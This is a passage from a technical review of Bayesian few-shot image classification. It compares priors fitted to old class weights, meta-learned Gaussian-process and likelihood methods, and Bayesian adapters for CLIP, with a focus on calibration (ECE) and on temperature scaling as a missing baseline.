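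When predictions are pooled over all 600 tasks, chance would account for only about half a percentage point of the ECE if the predictions were independent. They are not, because the 20 new classes have only 12,000 images in total, which recur across tasks. The results show that the prior from these 80 classes suits these 20 on average, but not that it gives the right confidence within each task, since overconfident and underconfident tasks can cancel in the pooled ECE.

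### A fitted prior without averaging

Bauer and colleagues obtained their main results with the MAP estimate, not by averaging over the posterior. The prior is therefore the only Bayesian part of the classifier, and any gain in calibration over another L2-regularised classifier on the same features comes from the strength of the regularisation.

In a separate test on CIFAR-100, Bauer and colleagues averaged over samples of the new weights drawn with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. This gave only slightly better calibration than the MAP estimate, and they judged the improvement too small to justify the extra computation.

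Świątkowski reports that these experiments used a small convolutional network with 128 features, trained on 80 randomly chosen classes. The tests used 20 sets of five new classes, with five different draws of support images for each set and all 100 test images for each class. The sampler was NUTS, a version of HMC that sets its step sizes automatically. Each run discarded the first 500 weight settings and averaged the predictions of the next 2,000. With Gaussian priors, MAP and HMC performed almost identically.

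HMC did better than MAP with Laplace priors, which have a sharp peak at zero and heavier tails than a Gaussian. This is likely because the MAP estimate is unrepresentative of the posterior. It sets many weights to exactly zero, while almost every posterior sample has only nonzero weights. The benefit of averaging over samples can therefore depend on the shape of the prior.

The small difference with Gaussian priors fits the theory if the fitted prior is narrow relative to the length of the feature vectors. A narrow prior leaves little for averaging to correct, as in the two-class example of the previous section. However, the calibration curves in Świątkowski's dissertation cover only 5-shot tasks. Averaging might help more in 1-shot tasks, which leave more uncertainty about the weights.

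Świątkowski reports that averaging over the parameters of the fitted distribution, $\theta$, did give better calibration curves on CIFAR-100. These parameters are uncertain because they come from only 80 vectors. Integrating over them, instead of using their most probable values, turns a Gaussian prior into a Student t-distribution with heavier tails. This is a better prior, and it helps even if the new weights are then a MAP estimate.

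Burgess and colleagues varied the prior while keeping the averaging fixed. They split CIFAR-100 into 80 base and 20 new classes and sampled the new weights using either a full-covariance Gaussian prior, which includes correlations between features, or a spherical one centred on zero. In 1-shot tasks, the full-covariance classifier reached almost 40% accuracy, compared with 34% for a nearest-neighbour rule and 30% for a softmax classifier with a fixed L2 penalty. When they broadened the full-covariance prior too much, its advantage over the spherical one nearly disappeared. A faster variational approximation was about two percentage points less accurate than sampling. These results show that a good prior improves accuracy, but they don't measure calibration.

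### What 80 weight vectors can determine

An isotropic Gaussian has only one variance to estimate, while a Gaussian with a full covariance matrix for 256 features has 32,896 distinct variances and covariances, more than the 20,480 entries in all the old weights together. After subtracting their mean, the 80 old weight vectors span at most 79 dimensions, so their sample covariance is exactly zero in at least 177 of the 256 directions. A prior based on that covariance alone would rule out new weight vectors that differ from the mean in those directions.

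Świątkowski avoids this with a normal-inverse-Wishart distribution, a standard prior for the mean and covariance of a Gaussian. It mixes the sample covariance with a default one, so that no direction has zero variance. Burgess and colleagues instead added a constant to the diagonal of the sample covariance. Accuracy fell when this constant was very small, especially with more than 20 labelled images per class. Such a prior has too little variance in directions where the old classes' weights did not vary.

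To compare priors, Świątkowski fitted each one to the weight vectors of 70 base classes and computed the log density it gave to the other 10. This method holds out classes instead of images, so it needs no labels from the new task. The second column of the table below is for 5,000 more vectors from retraining the last layer on 1,000 random sets of five base classes. Higher values are better, but values are comparable only within a column.

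| Prior | 80 original vectors | 5,000 retrained vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic Gaussian | 175.9 | 351.0 |
| Full Gaussian, most probable parameters | 196.1 | 428.4 |
| Full Gaussian, integrated over parameters | 200.6 | 432.4 |
| Mixture of 10 full Gaussians | 186.9 | 483.8 |

On the original vectors, the full Gaussians are clearly better than the isotropic one, so the old weights contain information beyond their overall size. A mixture of Gaussians does worse than a single full Gaussian. The weights of similar classes lie close together, so a mixture could in principle give animals, vehicles and plants their own clusters, but 70 vectors are too few to estimate ten clusters in 128 dimensions.

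With the retrained vectors, the mixture had the highest density. It was also well calibrated and had better accuracy and log-likelihood on new classes than single Gaussians fitted to the same vectors. However, its accuracy only equalled that of the best single Gaussians fitted to the original 80 vectors. The prior has to capture the variety among classes, but the 5,000 retrained vectors still describe the same 80 classes, and Świątkowski found that the vectors for one class hardly changed when the other classes in the set did.

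Using fewer features makes the prior easier to estimate but discards information about the images. Świątkowski compared networks with 40, 128 and 256 features. The 256-feature network was the most accurate on new classes with every type of prior, so better features mattered more than a more precise prior. Its accuracy was 56% for 1-shot and 69% for 5-shot classification, compared with 53% and 67% for the 128-feature network.

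### Why the size of the old weights may mislead

The variance of the old weights depends on how somebody trained them, as well as on the classes. The table shows how much. For an isotropic Gaussian that fits well, the average log density of a vector is

$$-\frac{d}{2}\log(2\pi e\,\sigma^2).$$

With $d = 128$, the rise from 175.9 to 351.0 means $\sigma^2$ fell by a factor of about 15. The classes and the feature extractor were the same for both sets of vectors. Only the last layer's training differed, including its weight decay and the number of classes it distinguished.

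The $C = 2\sigma^2$ rule would therefore give a $C$ that is 15 times smaller for the retrained weights. In the 1-shot example with perpendicular support images, dividing a prior variance of 10 by 15 lowers the confidence on the query from 0.49 to 0.25, barely above the 0.20 of a uniform guess. Świątkowski did find that Gaussian priors fitted to the retrained weights made classifiers underconfident. The dissertation suggests this is because a Gaussian can't represent many near-copies of each class's vector. The much smaller weights are a simpler explanation, but no experiment distinguishes between the two.

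The rule moves the choice of regularisation from the new task to the base classes, which have plenty of validation images. Training the base network for best accuracy with too little weight decay will pass its oversized weights on to every new task.

The new classes may also need smaller weights than the old ones even if the base network is well calibrated. Świątkowski explains the size of softmax weights through a simple model in which the features of each class $k$ follow a Gaussian with mean $\mu_k$ and the same variance $s^2$ in every direction. By Bayes' rule, the class probabilities are then a softmax with

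$$w_k = \frac{\mu_k}{s^2}, \qquad b_k = -\frac{\lVert \mu_k \rVert^2}{2s^2},$$

for equally common classes, where $b_k$ is an offset added to the logit. The weight vectors of two classes should be far apart if the class means are far apart and the features vary little around them.

A network learns features that separate the base classes, so new classes will usually overlap more. In a 20-way 5-shot test with regularised logistic regression, Świątkowski measured an accuracy of 71% on the base classes and 42% on the new ones, using the same 128 features. According to the formula, the weight vectors of classes that overlap more should differ less. A prior copied from the old classes would then be too wide and would tend to make the new classifier overconfident. Errors in the few-shot MAP estimate may offset this, so the net effect has to be measured for each network.

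One could check the prior's width by setting some base classes aside while training the feature extractor, then using them to simulate few-shot tasks. Świątkowski's held-out vectors are a weaker test because the extractor had already trained on their classes, so they show only how well a prior describes another old class.

### Old and new classes together

Users often want a classifier that covers the old classes as well as the new ones. The base network still holds the weights of its old classes, so one can combine the old and new weight vectors in a single softmax. Bauer and colleagues tested this with 80 old and 5 new classes.

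Classifying old and new classes together is a harder test of the prior than classifying only new ones. If all the weights of a separate 5-way classifier are too large by the same factor, its predicted classes stay the same. In a joint classifier, where the old weights are the correct size, oversized new weights cause some images to be wrongly assigned to new classes. The mean of the prior also matters, because adding the same vector to all the new weights shifts the new classes' logits relative to those of the old classes, even though the differences among the new classes' logits stay the same.

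A MAP estimate is likely to favour the old classes when labels are scarce. A single support image provides evidence about its class vector in only one direction, and the prior pulls the other components to the mean. The new vector will therefore often be shorter than an old class's, and its logits smaller. Posterior averaging would partly counteract this, because uncertainty about one class's logit raises its probability when that probability is below one half. In the joint setting, averaging over the new weights could change which class is predicted, so the small effect of HMC on CIFAR-100's 5-way tasks doesn't establish how useful it would be here.

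### The feature extractor and the missing baseline

Bauer and colleagues also compared feature extractors. A VGG-style network, a plain convolutional design without shortcuts, gave better-calibrated classifiers on the new classes than deeper ResNets did. This agrees with Guo and colleagues' finding that deeper networks had a higher ECE, but the comparison is weak evidence that depth itself harms calibration on new classes. The networks also differed in their features and fitted $\sigma^2$, and calibration will differ if the assumed match between old and new weights fails by a different amount for each network. The later studies of ordinary image classification also found only a small effect of size within most families.

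Bauer and colleagues used the measures from Guo and colleagues' paper but did not compare their method with temperature scaling, the correction from that paper. The comparison would be especially informative because $C$ and the temperature have similar effects. In the example with perpendicular support images, they are interchangeable, so dividing the logits of the classifier with $C = 200$ by a temperature of 1.73 gives exactly the same probabilities as training with $C = 20$. With real features, changing $C$ also changes the directions of the weight vectors and may change some predictions, but much of its effect on confidence still comes from scaling all the logits by the same factor.

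The $C = 2\sigma^2$ rule is therefore an alternative to any other way of choosing one number before the task begins. A direct test would compare the rule's ECE and NLL on new classes with those of few-shot classifiers that use a fixed $C$ and one temperature fitted on simulated tasks from held-out base classes. Because the temperature is fitted to query labels, it can respond to errors in the features and in the MAP estimate. The rule uses only old weights, but it doesn't require setting any classes aside. Without such a test, the results show that a sensible prior width improves on a poorly chosen one, but not that it calibrates better than a temperature borrowed from other tasks.

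### Later versions of the idea

A fitted prior does not prevent overfitting in every kind of classifier. Świątkowski replaced the softmax layer with a small network with five hidden units and fitted a Gaussian prior to each of its two layers. In a 5-way task, this network has only 25 more weights than the softmax layer (665 instead of 640), but it overfitted the support images. It was about as accurate as unregularized logistic regression, and its predictions were overconfident. The prior treated the two layers as independent, although the effect of one layer's weights depends on the other's.

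*Enhancing Generalized Few-Shot Semantic Segmentation via Effective Knowledge Transfer* (2024) uses the weights of old classes in a similar way for segmentation, where a network assigns a class to every pixel. After each pass through the support images, the method adjusts the mean and standard deviation of the new classes' weights to match those of the old classes. The paper uses "calibration" to mean this adjustment of the weights, not the agreement between confidence and accuracy.

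Other work changed how the prior is learned. In *Decision-Theoretic Meta-Learning*, Gordon, Bronskill, Bauer and colleagues (2018) trained a network to do the inference instead of fitting each task separately. *Shallow Bayesian Meta Learning for Real-World Few-Shot Recognition* keeps the features fixed, as Bauer and colleagues did, but puts the prior on the mean and covariance of each class's features instead of on softmax weights. It uses the same normal-inverse-Wishart family that Świątkowski had applied to old weight vectors. The posterior mean for a new class is a weighted average of the prior mean and the mean of its support images. Averaging over the remaining uncertainty gives a Student t-distribution, which can be computed exactly with a simple formula, without sampling.

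This method also learns the prior from a different signal, the NLL on query images in simulated tasks drawn from the base classes. For each task, it computes the posterior from the support images and adjusts the prior to lower the query NLL. A prior that makes the classifier overconfident on these tasks raises the NLL, so training corrects it. The method doesn't use the size of the old softmax weights. The paper builds both a MAP version and a fully averaged one, and argues that point estimates discard uncertainty that could improve calibration. Because each version learns its own prior, a difference between their results may reflect both the averaging and the change in prior.

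For models such as CLIP, class names can supply a prior without any old weights. *BayesAdapter* reports that, in this setting, the calibration of CLAP, the most accurate method it compared, worsened as the number of labelled images per class grew, while the calibration of BayesAdapter's own approximate posterior steadily improved.

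## Bayesian meta-learning and Gaussian processes on few-shot tasks

Bauer and colleagues fitted their prior to the weights of old classes and relied on new classes being similar. Meta-learning instead trains the prior, and usually the feature extractor too, on thousands of simulated tasks, so that a few labels lead to good predictions. A typical training step computes the posterior from one task's support images, then adjusts the prior to make the true query labels more probable.

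Most of these methods date from 2018 to 2023 and use small convolutional networks. More recent work on new classes often starts from large pretrained models such as CLIP.

### Posteriors over weights

Several early methods build on MAML (2017), which learns initial weights that can be adapted to a new task with a few gradient steps on the support images. MAML produces one weight setting per task, while Bayesian MAML (2018) produces several, called particles, and averages their predictions. Amortized Bayesian Meta-Learning (2019) gives every weight in the network its own Gaussian and updates all of them with a few steps of variational inference. VERSA, by Gordon and colleagues, needs no gradient steps on a new task because a second network takes the support images as input and outputs a distribution over the last-layer weights.

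In *Bayesian Few-Shot Classification with One-vs-Each Pólya-Gamma Augmented Gaussian Processes*, Snell and Zemel reimplemented the first two Bayesian methods for comparison. Bayesian MAML was so slow that they adapted only the last layer, using 20 particles. For Amortized Bayesian Meta-Learning, they multiplied the Kullback–Leibler term of the variational objective by 0.01 and used the mean NLL instead of the sum. If that mean is over the support images, the ordinary posterior would require a factor of 1/25 in a 5-way 5-shot task and 1/5 in a 5-way 1-shot task. Using 0.01 would then have the same effect as counting every label 4 times in the 5-shot task and 20 times in the 1-shot task, which gives a cold posterior of the kind Wenzel and colleagues studied.

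### From weights to functions

A posterior can also describe the logits directly. Let $f(x) = w^\top x$ be the logit of one class for an image with features $x$, and let the prior on $w$ be a Gaussian with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. The logits of any set of images are then linear combinations of the same Gaussian variables, so they are jointly Gaussian. Their mean is zero, and their covariance is

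$$\mathrm{Cov}\bigl(f(x), f(x')\bigr) = x^\top\, \mathbb{E}[w w^\top]\, x' = \sigma^2\, x^\top x'.$$

A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A last layer with a Gaussian prior on its weights is therefore a Gaussian process. The covariance function of a Gaussian process is called its kernel.

Describing the model by its weights or by its functions gives the same predictions but requires different calculations. In a 5-way 5-shot task with 256 features, the posterior over weights covers 256 numbers per class, while the posterior over functions covers 25, one for each support image. Computing the posterior over functions takes time that grows with the cube of the number of support images, but this time is short when there are so few.

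Snell and Zemel mostly use the cosine kernel, which divides each feature vector by its length:

$$k(x, x') = s\,\frac{x^\top x'}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert x'\rVert}$$

Every logit then has the same prior variance $s$. If a query's feature vector is perpendicular to those of all support images, the labels provide no information about its logits, and each of the five classes gets a probability of 0.2. Meta-learning sets $s$ and the weights of the feature extractor.

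### Deep Kernel Transfer

A Gaussian process has an exact posterior if the observations are numbers with Gaussian noise, but not if they are class labels with a softmax likelihood. Patacchiola, Turner and colleagues, in *Bayesian Meta-Learning for the Few-Shot Setting via Deep Kernels* (2020), avoid this problem by treating labels as numbers. Their method, Deep Kernel Transfer, sets up one regression per class, with a target of 1 for images of that class and −1 for all others. If $K$ contains the kernel values between support images, $k_*$ those between the query and the support images, $k_{**}$ the kernel value of the query with itself, and $\epsilon^2$ is the noise variance, the query's output has mean and variance

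$$m = k_*^\top (K + \epsilon^2 I)^{-1} y, \qquad v = k_{**} - k_*^\top (K+\epsilon^2 I)^{-1} k_*.$$

Training maximises the marginal likelihood of each simulated task's support and query labels together. This likelihood also has an exact formula, so the method never has to estimate weights for an individual task.

Patacchiola and colleagues classify a query by applying the sigmoid function to each class's mean $m$ and choosing the class with the largest result. These probabilities do not depend on the variance $v$. Deep Kernel Transfer therefore does not average class probabilities over the posterior, although it learns a prior over functions.

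Converting the outputs to probabilities also limits confidence. If the outputs match their targets exactly, the true class gets $\sigma(1) = 0.73$ and each of the other four gets $\sigma(-1) = 0.27$. Dividing by the sum over all five classes gives the true class a confidence of only 0.40.

### One-vs-each likelihood with Pólya-Gamma variables

Snell and Zemel wanted a likelihood designed for classes that still allows efficient inference. They start from a lower bound on the softmax that Titsias published in 2016:

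$$p(y=i \mid f) = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\neq i} e^{-(f_i-f_j)}} \;\ge\; \prod_{j\neq i}\sigma(f_i-f_j)$$

The bound holds because multiplying out the factors $1+e^{-(f_i-f_j)}$ gives the denominator on the left plus further positive terms. Snell and Zemel use the product on the right as the likelihood. This likelihood is called one-vs-each because it compares the true class with each of the others separately.

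Each factor depends on a single margin $\psi = f_i - f_j$, and this makes a second step possible. The sigmoid function can be written as

$$\sigma(\psi) = \tfrac12\, e^{\psi/2}\int_0^\infty e^{-\omega\psi^2/2}\,p(\omega)\,d\omega,$$

where $p(\omega)$ is a Pólya-Gamma distribution. For a fixed value of the auxiliary variable $\omega$, the exponent is a quadratic function of $\psi$, as in a Gaussian. Combining it with a Gaussian prior on the logits therefore gives a Gaussian posterior.

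The true values of $\omega$ are unknown, so the method uses Gibbs sampling, which draws the two sets of unknowns in turn:

1. Given the current logits, draw a new $\omega$ for every margin from a Pólya-Gamma distribution that depends on that margin.
2. Given all the $\omega$, draw new logits for the support images from the resulting Gaussian.

Repeating these steps enough times produces samples from the posterior. Snell and Zemel run 50 rounds in 20 parallel chains for each test task. The value of $\omega$ determines how tightly a label constrains the logits. Its average falls from 0.25 when the margin is zero to 0.12 when the margin is 4, so a label has less influence once the classifier fits it well.

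For a query image, each set of $\omega$ gives a Gaussian distribution over the logits. The method averages the one-vs-each formula over this distribution by numerical integration, one margin at a time, and then averages over the chains. Unlike in Deep Kernel Transfer, the uncertainty about the logits affects the predicted probabilities.

Snell and Zemel trained the kernel in two ways. One maximises the marginal likelihood of all labels in a task, as Deep Kernel Transfer does. The other minimises the NLL of the query labels given the support labels.

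### How confident each likelihood is before any labels

The likelihood determines what a given set of logits means. To compare likelihoods, Snell and Zemel drew five logits from a standard normal distribution 50,000 times and recorded the confidence under each formula. They also included logistic-softmax, which replaces the exponentials in the softmax with sigmoids:

$$p(y=k\mid f)=\frac{\sigma(f_k)}{\sum_c \sigma(f_c)}$$

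Logistic-softmax rarely gave a confidence above 0.4, so they call it underconfident *a priori*. They call the one-vs-each and Gaussian likelihoods overconfident because these often gave high confidence. A single set of logits, 2 for one class and 0 for the other four, shows the same pattern after normalisation.

| Likelihood | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Logistic-softmax | 0.31 |
| Softmax | 0.65 |
| One-vs-each | 0.91 |
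| Gaussian, noise variance 1 | 0.93 |

Under logistic-softmax, a class with a logit of 2 gets less than twice the probability of a class with a logit of 0, because a sigmoid can't exceed one. One-vs-each treats a single label as four separate pieces of evidence, one against each of the other classes. Snell and Zemel note that likelihoods of this type can make the posterior too narrow. The Gaussian likelihood, once normalised over the classes, equals a softmax with all logits doubled, which is the same as a temperature of 0.5.

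High or low confidence at this stage is not yet a calibration error, because training can adjust the kernel's scale and the prior mean. Snell and Zemel found that learning a constant mean improved the calibration of logistic-softmax.

In *Revisiting Logistic-softmax Likelihood in Bayesian Meta-Learning for Few-Shot Classification*, Ke, Cao and colleagues explain why the mean matters. For very negative logits, $\sigma(f)$ is almost equal to $e^f$, so logistic-softmax approaches the ordinary softmax as the mean falls. Subtracting 5 from all five logits in the example raises the confidence from 0.31 to 0.64.

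They also divide the logits by a temperature $\tau$ in the likelihood. As $\tau$ approaches zero, all the probability goes to the class with the largest logit if every logit is negative, but if any are positive, it is split evenly among their classes. With $\tau = 0.2$, their classifier's accuracy on 1-shot bird tasks rose from 60.9% to 65.2%. They replace Gibbs sampling with a mean-field approximation that needs only two update steps per task.

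Newer methods still change the likelihood to make inference easier, as the 2026 variational filter of Marković and colleagues does.

Linghu and colleagues place a Dirichlet distribution on the class probabilities, rather than a distribution on weights or functions. Their network outputs the Dirichlet's parameters, a positive number $\alpha_k$ for each class. A pretrained network supplies prior values, and a second network, trained on simulated tasks, adds to them. The predicted probability of class $k$ is the Dirichlet mean, $\alpha_k/\sum_j \alpha_j$.

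The training loss includes a penalty of strength $\lambda$ that pulls this distribution towards a uniform one. By their calculation, the loss is lowest when $\alpha$ is $1+1/\lambda$ for the true class and 1 for the others. In a 5-way task, this gives a confidence of 0.73 for $\lambda = 0.1$ and 0.96 for $\lambda = 0.01$. The penalty thus limits confidence much as label smoothing does, and may account for any gain in calibration.

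### The 5-shot calibration benchmark

Snell and Zemel measured calibration on 3,000 random 5-way 5-shot tasks per dataset, using a network with four convolutional layers. Ke and colleagues list these results alongside their own. The table gives ECE in percent for new bird species, new *mini*ImageNet classes, and birds after training on *mini*ImageNet.

| Method | Training objective | Birds | *mini*ImageNet | *mini*ImageNet to birds |
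|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline++ (cosine classifier) | Ordinary training, then new last layer | 42.1 | 39.5 | 31.5 |
| RelationNet | Squared error | 43.8 | 33.0 | 23.4 |
| Matching Networks | Query NLL | 2.3 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Prototypical Networks | Query NLL | 3.4 | 3.5 | 0.9 |
| Deep Kernel Transfer | Marginal likelihood | 18.7 | 28.7 | 23.6 |
| Bayesian MAML | Query NLL | 1.8 | 2.7 | 4.8 |
| Logistic-softmax, Gibbs | Marginal likelihood | 37.1 | 27.7 | 22.0 |
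| Logistic-softmax, Gibbs | Query NLL | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| One-vs-each | Marginal likelihood | 2.6 | 2.6 | 4.9 |
| One-vs-each | Query NLL | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Logistic-softmax with $\tau$, mean-field | Marginal likelihood (bound) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Logistic-softmax with $\tau$, mean-field | Query NLL | 1.8 | 2.5 | 1.0 |

Matching Networks and Prototypical Networks are not Bayesian. They compare a query with the support images or with each class's mean feature vector.

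Ke and colleagues write that they first tuned a temperature on the validation set. They probably did this only for their own method, in the last two rows. Baseline++ classifies 79% of the bird images correctly, so it can be overconfident by at most 21 points on average. Its ECE of 42% must therefore come mostly from underconfidence, which a fitted temperature would have largely removed.

A second study supports this reading. *Gaussian Process Meta Few-shot Classifier Learning via Linear Discriminant Laplace Approximation* fitted a temperature for every method, and Baseline++ had an ECE of only 2.0% on the same kind of task. Snell and Zemel do not describe any temperature fitting in their procedure.

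The improvement from 37.1% to 0.5% for logistic-softmax therefore does not show how much the new likelihood helps, since the older version would also have improved with a fitted temperature. Deep Kernel Transfer's result on birds may also be unreliable, because the original table lists the same ECE and maximum error for another method, which may be a copying mistake. Its *mini*ImageNet result fits the limit on confidence described above. Its accuracy is 63% and its ECE is 29%, which implies a mean confidence of about 34% if the method is underconfident throughout.

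The rows from Snell and Zemel allow cleaner comparisons. Changing only the training objective of the Gibbs version of logistic-softmax reduced its ECE on birds from 37.1% to 2.4%. Changing the likelihood to one-vs-each instead, while keeping the marginal likelihood objective, reduced it to 2.6%.

The benefit of the posterior is less clear. Matching Networks and Prototypical Networks had ECEs of 1.9 to 3.5% on birds and *mini*ImageNet, and Bayesian MAML had 1.8 and 2.7%. All three train on the query NLL. This objective penalises overconfidence and underconfidence on thousands of simulated tasks, so it can set the scale of the logits much as a temperature fitted on those tasks would.

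The one-vs-each classifier trained on the query NLL did better than all of these. However, the benchmark doesn't include a classifier with the same likelihood and objective but without averaging, so it can't show how much of the advantage comes from the posterior.

### Results with and without a fitted temperature

*Shallow Bayesian Meta Learning for Real-World Few-Shot Recognition* makes this kind of comparison for its method, MetaQDA, which learns a prior over the mean and covariance of each class's features. The table gives ECE in percent on *mini*ImageNet before and after temperature scaling, using the temperature that gave the lowest ECE on validation tasks.

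| Classifier | 4-layer network, 1-shot | 4-layer network, 5-shot | 28-layer network, 1-shot | 28-layer network, 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 8.54; 3.56 | 7.48; 2.88 | 33.23; 4.93 | 36.84; 2.31 |
| MetaQDA, MAP estimate | 8.03; 2.75 | 5.27; 0.89 | 31.17; 3.94 | 17.37; 0.94 |
| MetaQDA, posterior average | 4.32; 2.33 | 2.92; 0.45 | 30.68; 2.71 | 15.86; 0.74 |

With the 4-layer network and no temperature, averaging over the posterior reduced the ECE by almost half compared with the MAP estimate. But an ordinary linear classifier with a fitted temperature had a slightly lower ECE than the posterior average without one (3.56% versus 4.32% in 1-shot tasks and 2.88% versus 2.92% in 5-shot tasks).

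With the 28-layer network, averaging alone hardly improved calibration. The ECEs were still 31% and 16%, close to the classifier's error rates of 32% and 16%, as one would expect if it were nearly certain of every prediction. Adding a temperature brought both ECEs below 3%.

Averaging still had the lower ECE after temperature scaling, by 0.2 to 1.2 points, though the separately learned priors may account for some of the difference.

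The paper also tests how the prior affects accuracy. In 5-shot tasks with the 4-layer network, the same type of classifier was right 34% of the time with no prior, 71% with a simple fixed prior and 73% with the learned one, so most of the gain came from having any reasonable prior.

In the 2021 paper where they fitted temperatures for all methods, Kim and Hospedales propose the Laplace discriminant method, which keeps the softmax likelihood. The usual Laplace approximation needs several optimisation steps to find the MAP estimate for each task. They replace that estimate with $w_j = \mu_j/s^2$, the formula Świątkowski used to explain the size of softmax weights, where $\mu_j$ is the mean feature vector of the class's support images. With one image per class, the estimated within-class variance $s^2$ is zero, so they choose $s^2$ to make the average squared length of the weight vectors equal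 to $\beta^2 d$, the value expected under a Gaussian prior with variance $\beta^2$ and $d$ features. The support images therefore determine the directions of the weight vectors, while the learned prior determines their overall length. The method then places a Gaussian around these weights and averages the predictions from ten samples. Inference takes about 7 milliseconds per task, compared with 11 to 14 for the usual Laplace approximation.

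After temperature scaling, the ECEs on bird tasks, in percent, were as follows.

| Method | 1-shot | 5-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypical Networks | 1.07 | 0.93 |
| MAML | 1.14 | 2.47 |
| Deep Kernel Transfer | 2.62 | 1.15 |
| Laplace discriminant method | 0.74 | 1.34 |

The Laplace discriminant method was best in 1-shot tasks and the non-Bayesian Prototypical Networks were best in 5-shot tasks, so Bayesian methods had no consistent advantage once every method used a fitted temperature. All four results benefit from temperatures fitted on other tasks drawn from the test classes. Both studies say they follow the procedure of Patacchiola and colleagues, but Ke and colleagues fitted the temperature on validation data before measuring ECE.

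### Tasks that do not match the prior

Averaging over the posterior gives calibrated probabilities across tasks only if the tasks come from the assumed prior. A prior trained on *mini*ImageNet, which covers many kinds of objects, may not suit tasks that require telling bird species apart. The benchmark tests this in its last column.

The one-vs-each classifier trained on the query NLL had an accuracy of 67% on new *mini*ImageNet classes and 57% on birds, while its ECE rose from 0.8% to 2.0%. The gap between mean confidence and accuracy can't exceed the ECE, so mean confidence must have been 7 to 13 points lower on birds, roughly matching the drop in accuracy. Bayesian MAML's ECE rose from 2.7% to 4.8%. The ECE of Prototypical Networks, which is not Bayesian, fell from 3.5% to 0.9%, so a Bayesian method is not necessary for good calibration when moving from *mini*ImageNet to birds.

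The 0.7% that Ke and colleagues report may not be a test of a mismatched prior. In a similar experiment with handwritten characters, Kim and Hospedales take the validation tasks from the new dataset. If Ke and colleagues did the same, they fitted their temperature on labelled bird images from the new dataset.

Snell and Zemel also tested a more severe mismatch by adding strong noise to both support and query images. On *mini*ImageNet, Bayesian MAML's accuracy fell to 20.5%, about chance, and its Brier score was 0.96, worse than the 0.80 of a uniform guess. If the classifier had the same confidence on every image and divided the remaining probability evenly among the other classes, a score of 0.96 would correspond to a confidence of almost 0.6. The one-vs-each classifier trained on the query NLL did better, with 33% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.76.

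With heavy blur instead of noise, the same one-vs-each classifier was more accurate than Prototypical Networks (39% versus 37%) but had a worse Brier score (0.78 versus 0.74). Its probabilities were therefore less reliable despite the averaging, probably because it was overconfident.

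## Bayesian adaptation of large pretrained models

Few-shot learning now often starts from a model pretrained on hundreds of millions of examples. The user freezes nearly all of its weights and fits a small number of new ones, called an adapter, to a few labelled images per class. This requires no base classes or simulated tasks.

*CLIP's Visual Embedding Projector is a Few-shot Cornucopia* (2024) distinguishes several families of methods for adapting CLIP, which can classify images from class names alone. Linear probing trains a new last layer, adapters add small trainable modules, and prompt tuning changes the text input. The paper's own method tunes the matrix that maps the image network's output into the space shared with text.

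A last layer added to a large pretrained model still has far more weights than a few-shot task has labels. Bauer and colleagues took their prior from the weights of old classes. With CLIP, the prior can instead use a separate starting vector for each new class, computed from the class's name.

### Class names as the centre of a prior

Silva-Rodríguez, Hajimiri and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Few-Shot Adaptation of Large Vision-Language Models*, measured how much class names help accuracy. They trained last layers on CLIP's frozen ResNet-50 features and averaged the accuracy over 11 datasets.

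| Classifier | 1 label per class | 4 labels | 16 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 57.7 | 57.7 | 57.7 |
| Last layer, random starting weights | 30.4 | 51.7 | 67.5 |
| Last layer, starting from the text vectors | 61.3 | 68.0 | 74.4 |
| CLAP | 62.8 | 69.1 | 74.6 |

With one or four labels per class, a last layer trained from random weights was less accurate than CLIP with no labels at all. Starting from the text vectors removed this problem, although training could still move the weights far from them. CLAP, short for class-adaptive linear probe, adds a penalty on that movement. If $t_c$ is CLIP's text vector for class $c$ and $w_c$ the class's last-layer weights, CLAP minimises

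$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log p(y_i \mid x_i, W) \;+\; \sum_{c=1}^{C} \lambda_c \lVert w_c - t_c \rVert^2.$$

Up to a constant, the penalty is the negative log-density of a Gaussian with mean $t_c$ and variance $1/(2\lambda_c)$ in every direction. CLAP's solution is therefore the MAP estimate under that prior, as *BayesAdapter* proves. Ordinary weight decay corresponds to a Gaussian prior with every mean at zero. CLAP's equivalence to MAP estimation is not quite exact in practice, because CLAP also rescales each class vector to length one after every update.

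Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues set $\lambda_c$ to the average probability that zero-shot CLIP gives to class $c$ on that class's support images, so that they don't need validation images. If CLIP already recognises a class well, with an average probability of 0.8, the class's vector is pulled more strongly towards the text ($\lambda_c = 0.8$) than the vector of a class with an average of 0.1.

They had a good reason to avoid validation images. The 2024 supplement to *A Closer Look at the Few-Shot Adaptation of Large Vision-Language Models* describes how earlier adapters depended on settings chosen separately for each dataset, apparently using test labels. One such setting in TIP-Adapter multiplies the part of the logits that comes from the support images. TIP-Adapter's published code searches values from 1.17 to 7 for ImageNet, but from 10 to 50 for a dataset of flowers. This multiplier affects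 confidence as well as accuracy, so choosing it with test labels also lets those labels influence the adapter's calibration.

### From a single estimate to a posterior

BayesAdapter keeps CLAP's model and replaces the MAP estimate with a variational posterior $q(W)$, a Gaussian with a mean vector $\omega_c$ and a variance $s_c^2$ for each class. Training fits $q(W)$ to the exact posterior by minimising the usual variational objective, the expected NLL under $q$ plus $\mathrm{KL}(q(W)\,\Vert\,p(W))$.

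For a prior with standard deviation $\sigma$ and class vectors with $d$ entries, each class contributes the following amount to the KL term:

$$\frac{\lVert \omega_c - t_c \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2} + d\left[\frac{s_c^2}{2\sigma^2} - \frac12 - \log\frac{s_c}{\sigma}\right]$$

The first part of the KL term is CLAP's penalty with $\lambda = 1/(2\sigma^2)$. The second is smallest when $s_c = \sigma$, so the posterior narrows only if this improves the fit to the labels enough to outweigh the penalty. Each training step samples three sets of weights from $q$ to estimate the expected NLL, and the coefficient of the KL term rises gradually from zero. To classify a new image, BayesAdapter samples sets of weights from $q$ and averages their softmax outputs.

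CLIP's image vectors all have length one, and its logits are similarities multiplied by about 100. A variance of $s_c^2$ in every entry of a class vector therefore gives that class's logit a variance of about $10{,}000\,s_c^2$ for every image. In the earlier two-class formula, the divisor was larger for images unlike the support images, which lowered confidence on them. BayesAdapter uses one variance per class, so its averaging can't lower confidence more for unusual images in this way.

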